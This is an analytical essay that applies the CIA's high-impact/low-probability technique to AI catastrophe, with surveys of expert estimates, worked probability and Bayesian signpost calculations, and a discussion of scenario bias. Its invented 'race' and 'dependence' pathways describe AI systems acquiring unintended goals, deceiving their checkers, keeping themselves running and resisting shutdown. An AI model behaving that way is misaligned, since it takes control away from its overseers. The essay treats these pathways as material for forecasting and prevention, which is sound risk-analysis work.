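# High-impact/low-probability analysis applied to AI catastrophe

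## The technique and the cases it was made for

High-impact/low-probability analysis is an intelligence technique. An analyst takes an event that most colleagues think unlikely but that would have grave consequences, works out how it could happen, and lists the signs that it is beginning. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) counts it among its structured analytic techniques, written procedures that make an analyst's reasoning explicit so others can check it. Intelligence agencies wanted such procedures for wars, coups and revolutions. The same steps can be applied to an AI catastrophe, meaning that AI causes or enables millions of deaths or a permanent loss of human control over AI.

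### Why experts miss the exception

Analysts tend to see information that supports their expectations vividly and to give contrary information too little weight. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, described this confirmation bias in an essay that James Bruce reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (2016). He traced it to the mind-set that experienced analysts work from, a mental model of how things usually go in a given country. Davis did not think they could do without one. Most of the time events keep moving in the direction they were already moving, so the model gives good enough answers.

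Davis's fullest example is the Yom Kippur War. On 6 October 1973 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, received a CIA assessment that war between Israel and its neighbours was unlikely, hours after he had learned from other sources that it had started. The analysts knew that Egypt and Syria had mobilised. They took the troop movements for exercises or defence because they assumed that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would not start a war he was bound to lose, and that Egypt needed years to rebuild its air force first. Sadat planned instead to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet missiles. A decade later the analysts' supervisor recalled that they had agreed to wait for one particular sign before raising the alarm. When it came, they waited for another and then for a third, and the war was under way by the time they saw the third.

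Expertise did not help analysts foresee these events, and Davis thought it could hinder them. In August 1978, five months before the shah of Iran lost power, a senior CIA analyst who spoke Farsi and had worked on Iran for more than twenty years judged that the country was "not in a revolutionary or even a 'pre-revolutionary' situation". On 9 November 1989, CIA specialists were explaining to President George H. W. Bush why the Berlin Wall would probably stay up when a staff member came in and suggested turning on the television to see it being opened. One of the analysts who had misjudged events in Eastern Europe said afterwards that the more expertise colleagues had, the longer they took to see what was happening.

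Davis conceded that these are anecdotes. Because they come from a list of failures, they cannot show how often a confident expert was right to ignore an alarm. They do support the narrower point that warning analysts about bias does little to correct it. Davis cited a colleague's comparison with optical illusions, which still fool viewers who know about them. If the comparison holds, analysts need a procedure that makes them spend time on an unwelcome possibility whether or not they believe in it.

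### The CIA's primer

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law in 2004 that required US agencies to produce alternative analysis. In 2005 the CIA's Sherman Kent School, which trains its analysts, issued a primer of structured techniques. The public edition, *A Tradecraft Primer*, is dated March 2009. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, wrote a companion volume, also titled *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008). The CIA's public edition contains twelve techniques in three groups: diagnostic techniques for checking evidence and assumptions, contrarian techniques for challenging a settled view, and imaginative techniques for generating new ideas. High-impact/low-probability analysis is one of the contrarian techniques. Researchers have properly tested few of the twelve.

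The CIA recommends the technique when analysts and policymakers are convinced that an event is unlikely and have not thought much about what would follow if it happened. The agency's examples are the fall of the shah, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the reunification of Germany. To apply the technique, an analyst works through six steps.

1. Define the outcome clearly. The gravity of the outcome is what justifies spending time on something so unlikely, so a reader has to be able to see exactly what it is. "AI catastrophe" is too broad for this purpose. Loss of control over the AI systems that do a developer's research would be narrow enough to work with.
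2. Devise one or more pathways. A pathway is a chain of specific events that leads from the present to the outcome. It should be as precise as possible, because a vague one gives nobody anything to look for.
3. Insert triggers where they fit. These are sudden events that start a pathway or speed it up, such as a natural disaster, a leader's illness or a financial shock. Other countries and earlier periods are a good place to find them.
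4. Brainstorm with people of varied experience, who may think of triggers that are plausible but hard to predict.
5. List signposts for each pathway: observable events that would suggest it is under way.
6. Identify deflecting factors, which would stop the pathway or make its result less bad.

The cases from 1973 show why the fourth and fifth steps are needed. The chairman of the committee responsible for warning US intelligence leaders suspected that war was coming, and in two successive weeks called in the CIA's Middle East experts to tell them so. Both times the chairman gave way because the experts had studied the region for years, while the chairman had only recently begun to read about it closely. Including people with varied experience in a brainstorm is of little use if the newcomers defer to the specialists. In the supervisor's story, which bears on signposts, the analysts had signs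 in mind but could ask for one more each time. A written list drawn up in advance would at least have made it clear that they were adding requirements.

None of the six steps calls for a probability. The analyst takes it as given that the event could happen and asks how.

### Two neighbouring techniques

The primer's contrarian group includes two other methods that are easily confused with this one. In What If? analysis, the analyst assumes the event has happened and reasons backwards, asking at each stage what must have happened just before. In devil's advocacy, the analyst attacks the prevailing judgement by identifying its weakest assumptions and building the strongest case for a different conclusion.

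Iran in August 1978 illustrates the difference. A devil's advocate would have argued that the senior analyst was wrong and that a revolution was coming. Someone doing a What If? analysis would have assumed that the shah was gone by early 1979 and worked backward to explain how he fell. Someone doing a high-impact/low-probability analysis could have accepted the senior analyst's judgement and asked what the United States would lose if the shah fell, how that might happen, and what early signs Washington would see.

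In practice, high-impact/low-probability analysis closely resembles What If? analysis, which also produces pathways and signposts. The two differ mainly in where the analyst starts and how much attention the consequences get. Devil's advocacy is less similar because it produces an argument about what is true now, and colleagues who reject that argument have little reason to keep the paper.

### The odds before Pearl Harbor

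The CIA illustrates the technique with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, although the example is an odd fit for the name. On 27 November 1941 Stanley Hornbeck, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote an assessment that gave betting odds against war between the United States and Japan. Odds of *a* to one against an event correspond to a credence (the probability a person assigns to a claim) of 1/(*a* + 1), so five to one against is one chance in six.

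| War on or before | Odds against | Credence in war | Added since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 1941 | 5 to 1 | about 17% | 17 points in 18 days |
| 15 January 1942 | 3 to 1 | 25% | 8 points in 31 days |
| 1 March 1942 | even | 50% | 25 points in 45 days |

Japan attacked on 7 December, ten days after Hornbeck wrote. The attack does not prove his odds wrong, because one-in-six events do happen. But a one-in-six chance is the same as that of rolling a particular number on a die, and an even chance within about three months is not a low probability in any ordinary sense. Hornbeck nevertheless concluded that the country was not on the immediate verge of war, although his odds put the danger per day highest in the first eighteen days, at nearly one percentage point a day. That pattern is weak evidence of what he believed, because someone who offers five to one against war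 need only believe that its probability is at most one in six. His real credences may have been lower.

Washington's real oversight was the target. On the same day General George Marshall and Admiral Harold Stark, who headed the army and the navy, signed a *Memorandum for the President* (1941) that listed the Burma Road, Thailand, Malaya, the Netherlands East Indies, the Philippines and the Russian Maritime Provinces as places Japan might attack if negotiations failed, but not Hawaii. Yet according to *The War Reaches America*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, the secretaries of war and the navy, the army's chief of staff and its war planners had all warned of the danger to Pearl Harbor from time to time. They lost sight of it in the autumn of 1941, as they came to expect the first attack much nearer Japan.

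The example therefore fits the technique well if the outcome is an attack on the fleet in Hawaii, and badly if it is war with Japan. Officials thought war quite possible and had planned for it. They had stopped thinking about an attack on the fleet in Hawaii, and neither the odds nor the list of targets covered it. An analyst who had defined the outcome as "war" would probably have drawn pathways through Thailand and the Philippines, while one who had defined it as the loss of the Pacific Fleet in harbour would have had to ask how Japanese aircraft could get within range. It is easy to pick the right definition in hindsight, which is a reason to run the analysis on more than one.

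### Whether AI catastrophe qualifies

The first half of the CIA's condition is that people are convinced the event is unlikely. Some experts are convinced that AI catastrophe is unlikely, and others are not. The most useful recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed the institute's standing panel of AI experts, skilled generalist forecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. The survey asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years. It asked separately about a world of slow AI progress, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a world of rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

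| Median expert's credence | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Medians hide how widely estimates vary. An earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 150 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Well-known individuals disagree even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, calls it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild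 guess".

Some of the spread comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The 10% threshold in the 2026 survey means more than 800 million deaths. It leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die, so those figures probably understate the probability of AI catastrophe in the wider sense. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

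By the standard of the CIA's example, nearly all of these people consider AI catastrophe a low-probability event. The concerned group's 20% falls between Hornbeck's figures for December and January, though it covers most of a century and his covered weeks. Only someone near Yampolskiy's end of the range clearly does not consider it low-probability. That reader already expects the event, so a contrarian technique has no settled disbelief to challenge, though the pathways and signposts might still be useful.

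The other half of the condition, that people have thought little about the consequences, is harder to judge. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, after millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely debate and calculate the risk of human extinction. Many people have therefore heard of the worst consequence, but a probability of extinction doesn't describe how the world would get there or what anyone would notice on the way. Specialists can lack that description too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many of them, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. This doesn't make their low estimates wrong, but it does mean that a good part of the expert audience meets this half of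 the CIA's condition.

The technique appeals to such readers because it lets an analyst explore an unlikely event without disputing the prevailing judgement, which the CIA presents as one of its main benefits. A sceptic who puts the probability at 0.12% can keep that estimate and still agree that, if control over AI were lost, it would probably happen in one of a few ways, and that certain things would be visible first. Such a reader may also find the exercise worth the time, since the lowest median in the 2026 survey, 0.08% by 2030, multiplied by 800 million deaths gives 640,000 expected deaths, though Hinton's remark about guesses applies to that product as much as to any other. The sceptic does have to state in advance which observations would raise the estimate.

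## Writing the catastrophe scenario and estimating its probability

The CIA's first step is to define the outcome clearly, and "loss of control" is not yet defined clearly enough. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the US think tank RAND, uses the term for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether they met this definition. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly argues that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of what the term means in practice.

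### A date and a test

Analysts need an outcome with a date and a test that an outsider could apply. An invented example is that by the end of 2030, AI systems doing most of a leading developer's research pursue goals its staff did not set, and neither the developer nor its government can stop them. Analysts would have to decide what nearly every phrase in this example means.

| Phrase | Possible test |
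|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | All the other tests are met at some moment before 1 January 2031 |
| A leading developer | Its models rank in the top three on a public index that the analysts name in advance |
| Most of its research | AI systems choose and run more than half of its experiments, by computing time |
| Goals its staff did not set | Investigators find that the systems kept spending computing power on unauthorised work after staff tried to correct them |
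| Cannot stop them | The developer and the government have both ordered a shutdown, and the systems are still running 30 days later |

The thresholds are arbitrary, and another analyst might prefer sixty days. Fixing them in advance keeps anyone from changing them later, as the CIA's Middle East analysts changed their warning signs in 1973.

The last test misses cases in which a developer has lost control without noticing and so never orders a shutdown. The outcome as defined is therefore less probable than loss of control in the ordinary sense. The test also includes some cases it should exclude, because systems that resist shutdown for thirty days may still be shut down on the fortieth, and the loss has to be permanent to count as an AI catastrophe.

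### Two pathways and their triggers

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Axios summarises it, judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. An analyst describing a pathway from the present to loss of control has to explain how AI systems acquire those abilities and why nobody steps in while they do.

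In the race pathway, two developers are a few weeks apart. Each hands more of its research to AI systems because the systems work faster than people. Soon the systems produce more than the staff can read, so the staff check samples, and later they let other AI systems do the checking. One generation of systems picks up a goal nobody intended. Because those systems help train their successors, the goal survives into the next generation. By the time the staff notice, the systems have enough access to the company's computers to keep themselves running, and the government learns of the problem too late to help. The trigger is the rival's release of a model far stronger than anyone expected, which leads the developer's board to cancel the safety review planned for the following month.

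The dependence pathway can unfold without a race. The systems do good work for several years, and the developer stops hiring people who could do it by hand. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces come to rely on services that only these systems can maintain. Signs of unwanted goals appear slowly, and each has an innocent explanation. Turning the systems off would be ruinous, so managers postpone the decision, and a shutdown becomes more damaging with every month of delay. The trigger is a financial crash, after which the developer lays off the last researchers who understand how the systems work.

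Writing the second story exposes a fault in the table. Nobody in the story orders a shutdown, because everybody knows how much damage it would do, so the outcome could never meet the last test. The analyst has to let the outcome also count if the developer and the government both conclude, in documents that investigators can later read, that a shutdown would be too damaging to order. Repairing the definition like this is a normal part of the work, and a good reason to draft pathways before making any estimates.

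### How RAND built its extinction scenarios

People who study AI risk already take these steps, usually under the name risk modelling, although none of the main published examples appears to mention the CIA technique. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as building scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. It found that published scenarios tend to stay within one field, such as cyberattacks, and usually leave out part of the chain. Published estimates mostly measure what AI models can do, which is only one input to a risk estimate. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, also notes that AI risk assessment makes little use of structured techniques.

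RAND's 2025 report on extinction is one of the more thorough attempts to describe an AI catastrophe. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They assumed that the AI wanted to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate.

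The team rejected nuclear weapons as a means of extinction, because even all 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors. Pathogens were a plausible threat, though a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would, if the AI could get them made in secret. The team concluded that an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without people.

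RAND's team started from the end state and asked what an AI would need to reach it, which makes the exercise closer to What If? analysis than to a chain of events traced from the present. Vermeer's account contains no dates or triggers, and it gives no probability of extinction because the team doubted that such forecasts help policymakers.

The choice of outcome largely determined the answer. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could take control first and kill people later, by any means and at any speed. It cited the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and led the country to surrender. The comparison is weak evidence about AI because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded. But the group is right that loss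 of control is a lower bar than extinction. In the race pathway, the systems need only some of the four abilities RAND identified and can keep depending on people indefinitely.

### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed proposal for combining written scenarios with numerical estimates. It starts from an exercise that the US Treasury sets for insurers. Companies were told to suppose that a car bomb explodes in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 and scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about ten kilometres north-east. They had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack had ever happened, so they could not find the answer in their claims records.

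Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into three classes: those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. An event can move closer to the observed class but not away from it. An analyst who relies on history learns about an unimagined catastrophe when it happens, but writing a scenario can move it into the imagined class beforehand.

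The loss model comes from insurance. Catastrophes of a given type arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a loss *Z* with an average of ξ. If *n* of them have happened by time *t*, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

and the expected loss per year is λξ. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe happens once in 200 years on average and costs $400 billion. Then λ is 0.005 and the expected loss is $2 billion a year. An analyst who writes no scenarios notices a catastrophe of this kind only with some probability π, and so on average counts πλξ. If π is a quarter, that comes to $0.5 billion, which is $1.5 billion too little. The average also hides how uneven the losses are. Even if every such catastrophe cost exactly $400 billion, the standard deviation of one year's losses would be about $28 billion, fourteen times the mean.

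The $1.5 billion shortfall is relative to the scenario-based estimate, which may itself be wrong. If the true rate is a tenth of the estimated rate, the true expected loss is $0.2 billion a year, and the estimate from the analyst who wrote no scenarios is closer to it.

In the proposed procedure, an agency writes one scenario and sends it to a community of underwriters, the specialists who price insurance. They estimate how probable the event is and how much it would cost. The agency combines their answers with estimates for catastrophes that have already happened, publishes the scenario with the revised total, and begins another. The scenarios should specify in detail who acts, in what order and under what circumstances. They should also include a point where a different action would have prevented the loss, because that is where someone could intervene. In the race pathway, one such point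 is the board's decision to cancel the review.

So much detail makes the underwriters' job harder. Wright and Goodwin note in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* that any fully detailed scenario has an infinitesimal chance of coming true, so a bomb on that exact corner of Atlanta at that exact hour is extremely unlikely. For a probability to be useful, the writers have to say which class of events the story represents, perhaps any radioactive bomb in a large American city within a year.

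Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to be independent of each other. Writers may be anxious people, and imagining disasters for a living is unlikely to make them less anxious. Underwriters who had no part in the story can read it sceptically and give it a very low frequency. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) complain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that scenario writing and estimation often proceed as unconnected projects, so the estimators measure whatever they have data for and the scenarios never get a probability. The proposal is consistent with this complaint because the writers and underwriters work on the same text.

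The argument for independence depends on the underwriters estimating risk well. Carpenter and colleagues assume, but do not show, that the underwriters' error shrinks as the imagined catastrophe grows. They also consider underwriters who are as frightened as the writers. In that case, an inflated estimate could push the total past the point at which a regulator bans or delays AI, and an analyst would have done better to ignore the scenario. Insurers know a good deal about bombs and contaminated buildings but have no comparable experience with AI systems that resist shutdown.

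Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge two further problems. Their model treats catastrophes as independent, although attacks often cluster after someone discovers a new weakness. A misaligned AI might also read the published scenarios and do something not in them. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, which would make it harder for analysts to share and combine their work.

### A worked estimate

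The race pathway shows how an estimator turns a scenario into a probability. The probabilities here are illustrative and not based on data. Each one after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Each a third lower | Illustrative estimate | Each a third higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 AI does most of a leading developer's research, in a race that outpaces checking | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
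| The systems acquire goals that staff did not set, and the checks miss them | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The systems act on those goals persistently | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| Neither the developer nor its government can stop them | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **All four** | **0.18%** | **0.9%** | **2.8%** |

The probabilities in the middle column multiply to 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.009, or 0.9%. Few people could say why the second step deserves 0.3 and not 0.4. Yet raising all four probabilities by 0.1 roughly triples the answer, and lowering them all by 0.1 cuts it to about a fifth. Some of the errors would cancel out if they were independent, but an estimator who is generally gloomy about AI will probably be too high on all four.

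Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, which is easy to forget. By the fourth step, the systems have already deceived the people checking them, so they are more capable than AI systems in general. An analyst who forgets this might give the fourth step a probability of 0.05, and the product would fall to 0.15%. As Jackson and colleagues point out, most current models assume that the steps are independent, and this is seldom justified, since an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling every dependence soon becomes unmanageable, because five quantities have ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities have forty-five.

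Adding steps doesn't necessarily improve the estimate. If an estimator splits the first step, which has a probability of 0.5, into two equally likely steps, each needs a probability of about 0.71 to leave the result unchanged. Someone who thinks 0.6 sounds reasonable for both gets 0.36 instead of 0.5, which lowers the final estimate by 28%. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper worried that fine detail gives a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

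The 0.9% also covers only one pathway. If the dependence pathway had a probability of 0.5%, the chance that at least one of the two leads to the outcome would be between 0.9% and 1.4%, depending on how much they overlap, and unwritten pathways would add to it. The 0.9% is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's 1% for 2030 under rapid progress, but this is not evidence for it, because the institute asked about mass deaths and the four inputs here are invented.

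### Whether the story distorts the estimate

The most serious objection to this method is that a detailed story makes an event seem more likely than it is. A chain of events cannot be more probable than any single event in it, but people often judge that it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a test of this with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high figures) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion.

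Just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. John Carroll reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) that, before the 1976 American election, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Wright and Goodwin add that the effect is strong when each event in a story causes the next, which is how the CIA tells analysts to build a pathway.

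In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that AI scenarios can distort people's judgments of probability. Vivid scenarios seem more likely as events are added, and frightening ones lead people to ignore probability altogether. As an example of the harm this can do, they cite Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was never very likely. Planning for one encouraged the military to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. Montgomery and Nelson still favour writing scenarios, because they think people who don't will rely on familiar stories without noticing.

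The evidence most relevant to forecasting comes from two experiments in Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), one on the future of Canada and one on the future of Japan. Participants judged the probabilities of several broad futures, such as Quebec leaving Canada or staying, and worked through more specific scenarios that led to each. The exercise raised their probabilities for many futures at once, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. Their accuracy fell because they had moved probability towards dramatic changes that mostly did not happen. Open-minded participants, who were the better forecasters in Tetlock's other work, were affected more than the dogmatic ones. The Canadian result deserves some caution, since Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point. A high probability of secession was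 therefore reasonable, although totals above 100% were still a mistake.

Tetlock's result also casts doubt on the common remedy of writing several scenarios, which Wright and Goodwin suggest so that no single one seems inevitable. This may well stop people from fixating on one scenario, but Tetlock's participants had several and judged many of them too likely at the same time.

Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, former CIA officers who wrote a standard handbook of structured techniques, reply that scenarios are meant to prepare people for more than one future and tell them what to watch for, not to predict what will happen. This is a fair defence of an analyst who follows the CIA's six steps and gives no probability, although readers will still form an impression of the odds. It does not justify the 0.9%, which is an estimate of how likely the scenario is.

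Separating the writers from the estimators partly answers the objection. It removes the author's attachment to the story, and multiplying the steps prevents anyone from rating the whole chain as more likely than its least likely step. But the forecasters in Istanbul had written nothing, and reading a single sentence was enough to mislead them. Several pages about a catastrophe can mislead underwriters in the same way, distorting their estimate of each of the four factors. Experience doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In Tetlock's larger study, which Wright and Goodwin summarise, about 280 experts made some 28,000 predictions and usually did no better than simple statistical models. Weather forecasters give reliable probabilities partly because they find out the next day whether they were right, and nobody estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe gets that feedback.

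A stronger safeguard would be to repeat the Istanbul design. One group of estimators would see only the outcome, with its date and tests, and estimate its probability. Another would read the race pathway and estimate the probability of reaching the outcome that way. If the first group answered 0.3% and the second 0.9%, the estimates would be inconsistent, because one pathway to an outcome cannot be more probable than the outcome itself. The comparison would not show which group was closer to the truth, since the story may have frightened its readers or shown them a danger that the other group had overlooked.

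## Choosing signposts and finding what could prevent the outcome

Once analysts have a pathway, the CIA's fifth step is to list signposts, the observable signs that the pathway is under way. Like the outcome itself, a signpost needs a date and a test that an outsider could apply. It also has to appear while there is still time to act. AI systems ignoring a shutdown order for thirty days would be nearly conclusive evidence, but by then the outcome would have happened. A signpost should also be much more probable if the pathway is under way than if it isn't. This is easy to overlook because an event that fits the pathway perfectly can fit more benign explanations just as well.

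### What a signpost is worth

Suppose an analyst's credence that the race pathway is under way is 1%, close to the earlier illustrative estimate of 0.9%. "Under way" means here that events will end in the outcome unless someone does something new. The analyst considers two signposts, both invented:

- Unauthorised work: before July 2027, outside investigators find a leading developer's systems doing unauthorised work after staff have corrected them. The analyst gives this a probability of 0.8 on the pathway and 0.1 off it.
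- Shorter testing: before July 2027, the developer cuts the time it spends testing new models. This also has a probability of 0.8 on the pathway, but commercial pressure could easily cause it anyway, so the analyst gives it 0.6 off the pathway.

Bayes' rule gives the new credence. If *p* is the credence beforehand, *a* the signpost's probability on the pathway and *b* its probability off it, then the credence after seeing the signpost is

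*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

For unauthorised work, that is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099), or 7.5%. The likelihood ratio, *a*/*b*, is 8.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised work appears | 8 | 7.5% |
| Unauthorised work does not appear | 0.22 | 0.2% |
| Shorter testing appears | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| Shorter testing does not appear | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Two independent signposts, each as strong as unauthorised work, both appear | 64 | 39% |

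Even after such an alarming discovery, the probability that the pathway is under way is only 7.5%, because most such discoveries would occur where it is not. In a thousand worlds like this one, the pathway would be under way in ten, and investigators would find unauthorised work in eight of those. They would also find it in 99 of the other 990.

The 39% holds only if the two signposts are independent, both on the pathway and off it. Two newspaper reports of the same investigation count as one signpost. Partial overlap also weakens the evidence considerably. Suppose that once unauthorised work has appeared, the second signpost has a probability of 0.9 on the pathway and 0.5 off it, perhaps because the same sloppy engineering causes both. The second signpost then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and the credence after seeing both is 13%.

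A lack of reports is informative only if someone would have noticed the event. If investigators catch half of all unauthorised work, both probabilities halve, to 0.4 and 0.05. A discovery still raises the credence to 7.5%, but finding nothing lowers it only to 0.6%.

Intelligence analysts have a tool for ranking signposts, the Indicators Validator. They rate how likely each signpost is under each of several scenarios and discard those that are about equally likely under all of them. This method would rightly rule out shorter testing as a signpost. Critics object that the tool leaves out base rates (how probable each scenario was to begin with) and so leads analysts to look for the wrong things.

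The arithmetic above corrects this because it includes the starting credence. Checking for a signpost moves the credence up or down by an average of 2*p*(1 − *p*)|*a* − *b*|. For unauthorised work, that is 1.4 percentage points. A signpost with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, for a pathway with a starting credence of 0.01%, would get the same ratings but move the credence by only about a hundredth as much on average.

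A signpost that shifts a credence is worth paying for only if the shift could change a decision. Economists call the expected gain from better decisions the value of information. Suppose that delaying a new model costs $1 billion and would certainly avert a $20 billion loss if the pathway is under way. Delay is then worthwhile if the developer's credence that the pathway is under way is above 5%. At 1%, the developer goes ahead and accepts an expected loss of $200 million. If it instead watches for unauthorised work and delays only when that appears, it expects to lose $107 million to delays and $40 million to the cases it misses. The signpost therefore saves $53 million on average. Watching for shorter testing is worth nothing here, because seeing it would raise the credence only to 1.3%, which is still below 5%.

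With a loss of $1 trillion, a delay is worthwhile at any credence above 0.1%. The developer should then delay at once, and neither signpost could change that, since even the absence of unauthorised work leaves a credence of 0.2%. For a harm as large as an AI catastrophe, cheap measures are worth taking without waiting for a signpost, so signposts are most useful for deciding on expensive ones.

### Questions that forecasters can score

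Forecasters turn a signpost into a question with a definite answer. "AI research speeds up" might become "Will a named evaluator publish, before 1 July 2027, an estimate that a leading developer's models are improving at least three times as fast as in 2024?" They also have to specify how the question resolves if the evaluator publishes nothing. They often score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the answer is no and 0.64 if it is yes.

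Forecasters learn little from yes-or-no questions about rare events, because the answer is nearly always no. One of the two forecasters interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* prefers to forecast quantities in the middle of their range. For this signpost, that would mean forecasting the size of the evaluator's next estimate.

Scores can't show whether the likelihood ratio is right, because nobody can observe the pathway dozens of times, but forecasts can help identify a bad one. The analyst's figures imply a 10.7% chance that unauthorised work appears. If forecasters with a good record put it at 40%, and the analyst trusts them and keeps the 1% credence in the pathway and the 0.8 probability of unauthorised work appearing on it, the probability off the pathway has to rise from 0.1 to about 0.4. The likelihood ratio then falls to about 2, and a discovery would raise the credence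 only to 2%.

RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have combined scenarios with forecasting questions in a method they call integrated strategic forecasting. The organisers and the people who will use the results first agree on the topic, aims and time span. The team then writes scenarios and breaks each into drivers, subdrivers and signals. In the race pathway, rivalry between developers would be a driver, pressure on safety reviews a subdriver, and a board's decision to cancel a review a signal. The team turns signals into forecasting questions, keeps those with the highest value of information, and maps them under their drivers. As the forecasts change, the team updates the scenarios using the new probabilities and the forecasters' reasons. If an answer surprises the team, it rechecks the drivers and signals for mistakes. It briefs policymakers in time for their planning cycle and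 then repeats the process.

Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, similarly urge US intelligence agencies to supplement scenario planning and other structured techniques with forecasting. Forecasting has an obvious place in high-impact/low-probability analysis, because the CIA's steps produce a list of signposts but no way to tell which ones deserve attention.

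*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, is the most direct attempt to find good signposts for AI catastrophe. In April and May 2023, its sceptical and concerned participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to one of the top questions to narrow the twenty-point gap between the two groups by about one percentage point. Neither group moved far towards the other during the study. They were much closer on a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave a median probability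 of 30% and the concerned group 40%.

One point in twenty is discouraging for anyone who hopes that signposts will settle the argument, and the updating arithmetic suggests a reason. Suppose both groups accept the 0.8 and 0.1 for unauthorised work. If it appears, a sceptic at 0.12% moves to about 1% and a concerned person at 20% moves to 67%, so they end up further apart in percentage points. If it doesn't appear, the concerned person drops to 5%. A shared signpost of this kind therefore narrows the gap mainly when it doesn't appear, and its absence by a given date may only mean that it hasn't appeared yet.

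### Two observations from late 2026

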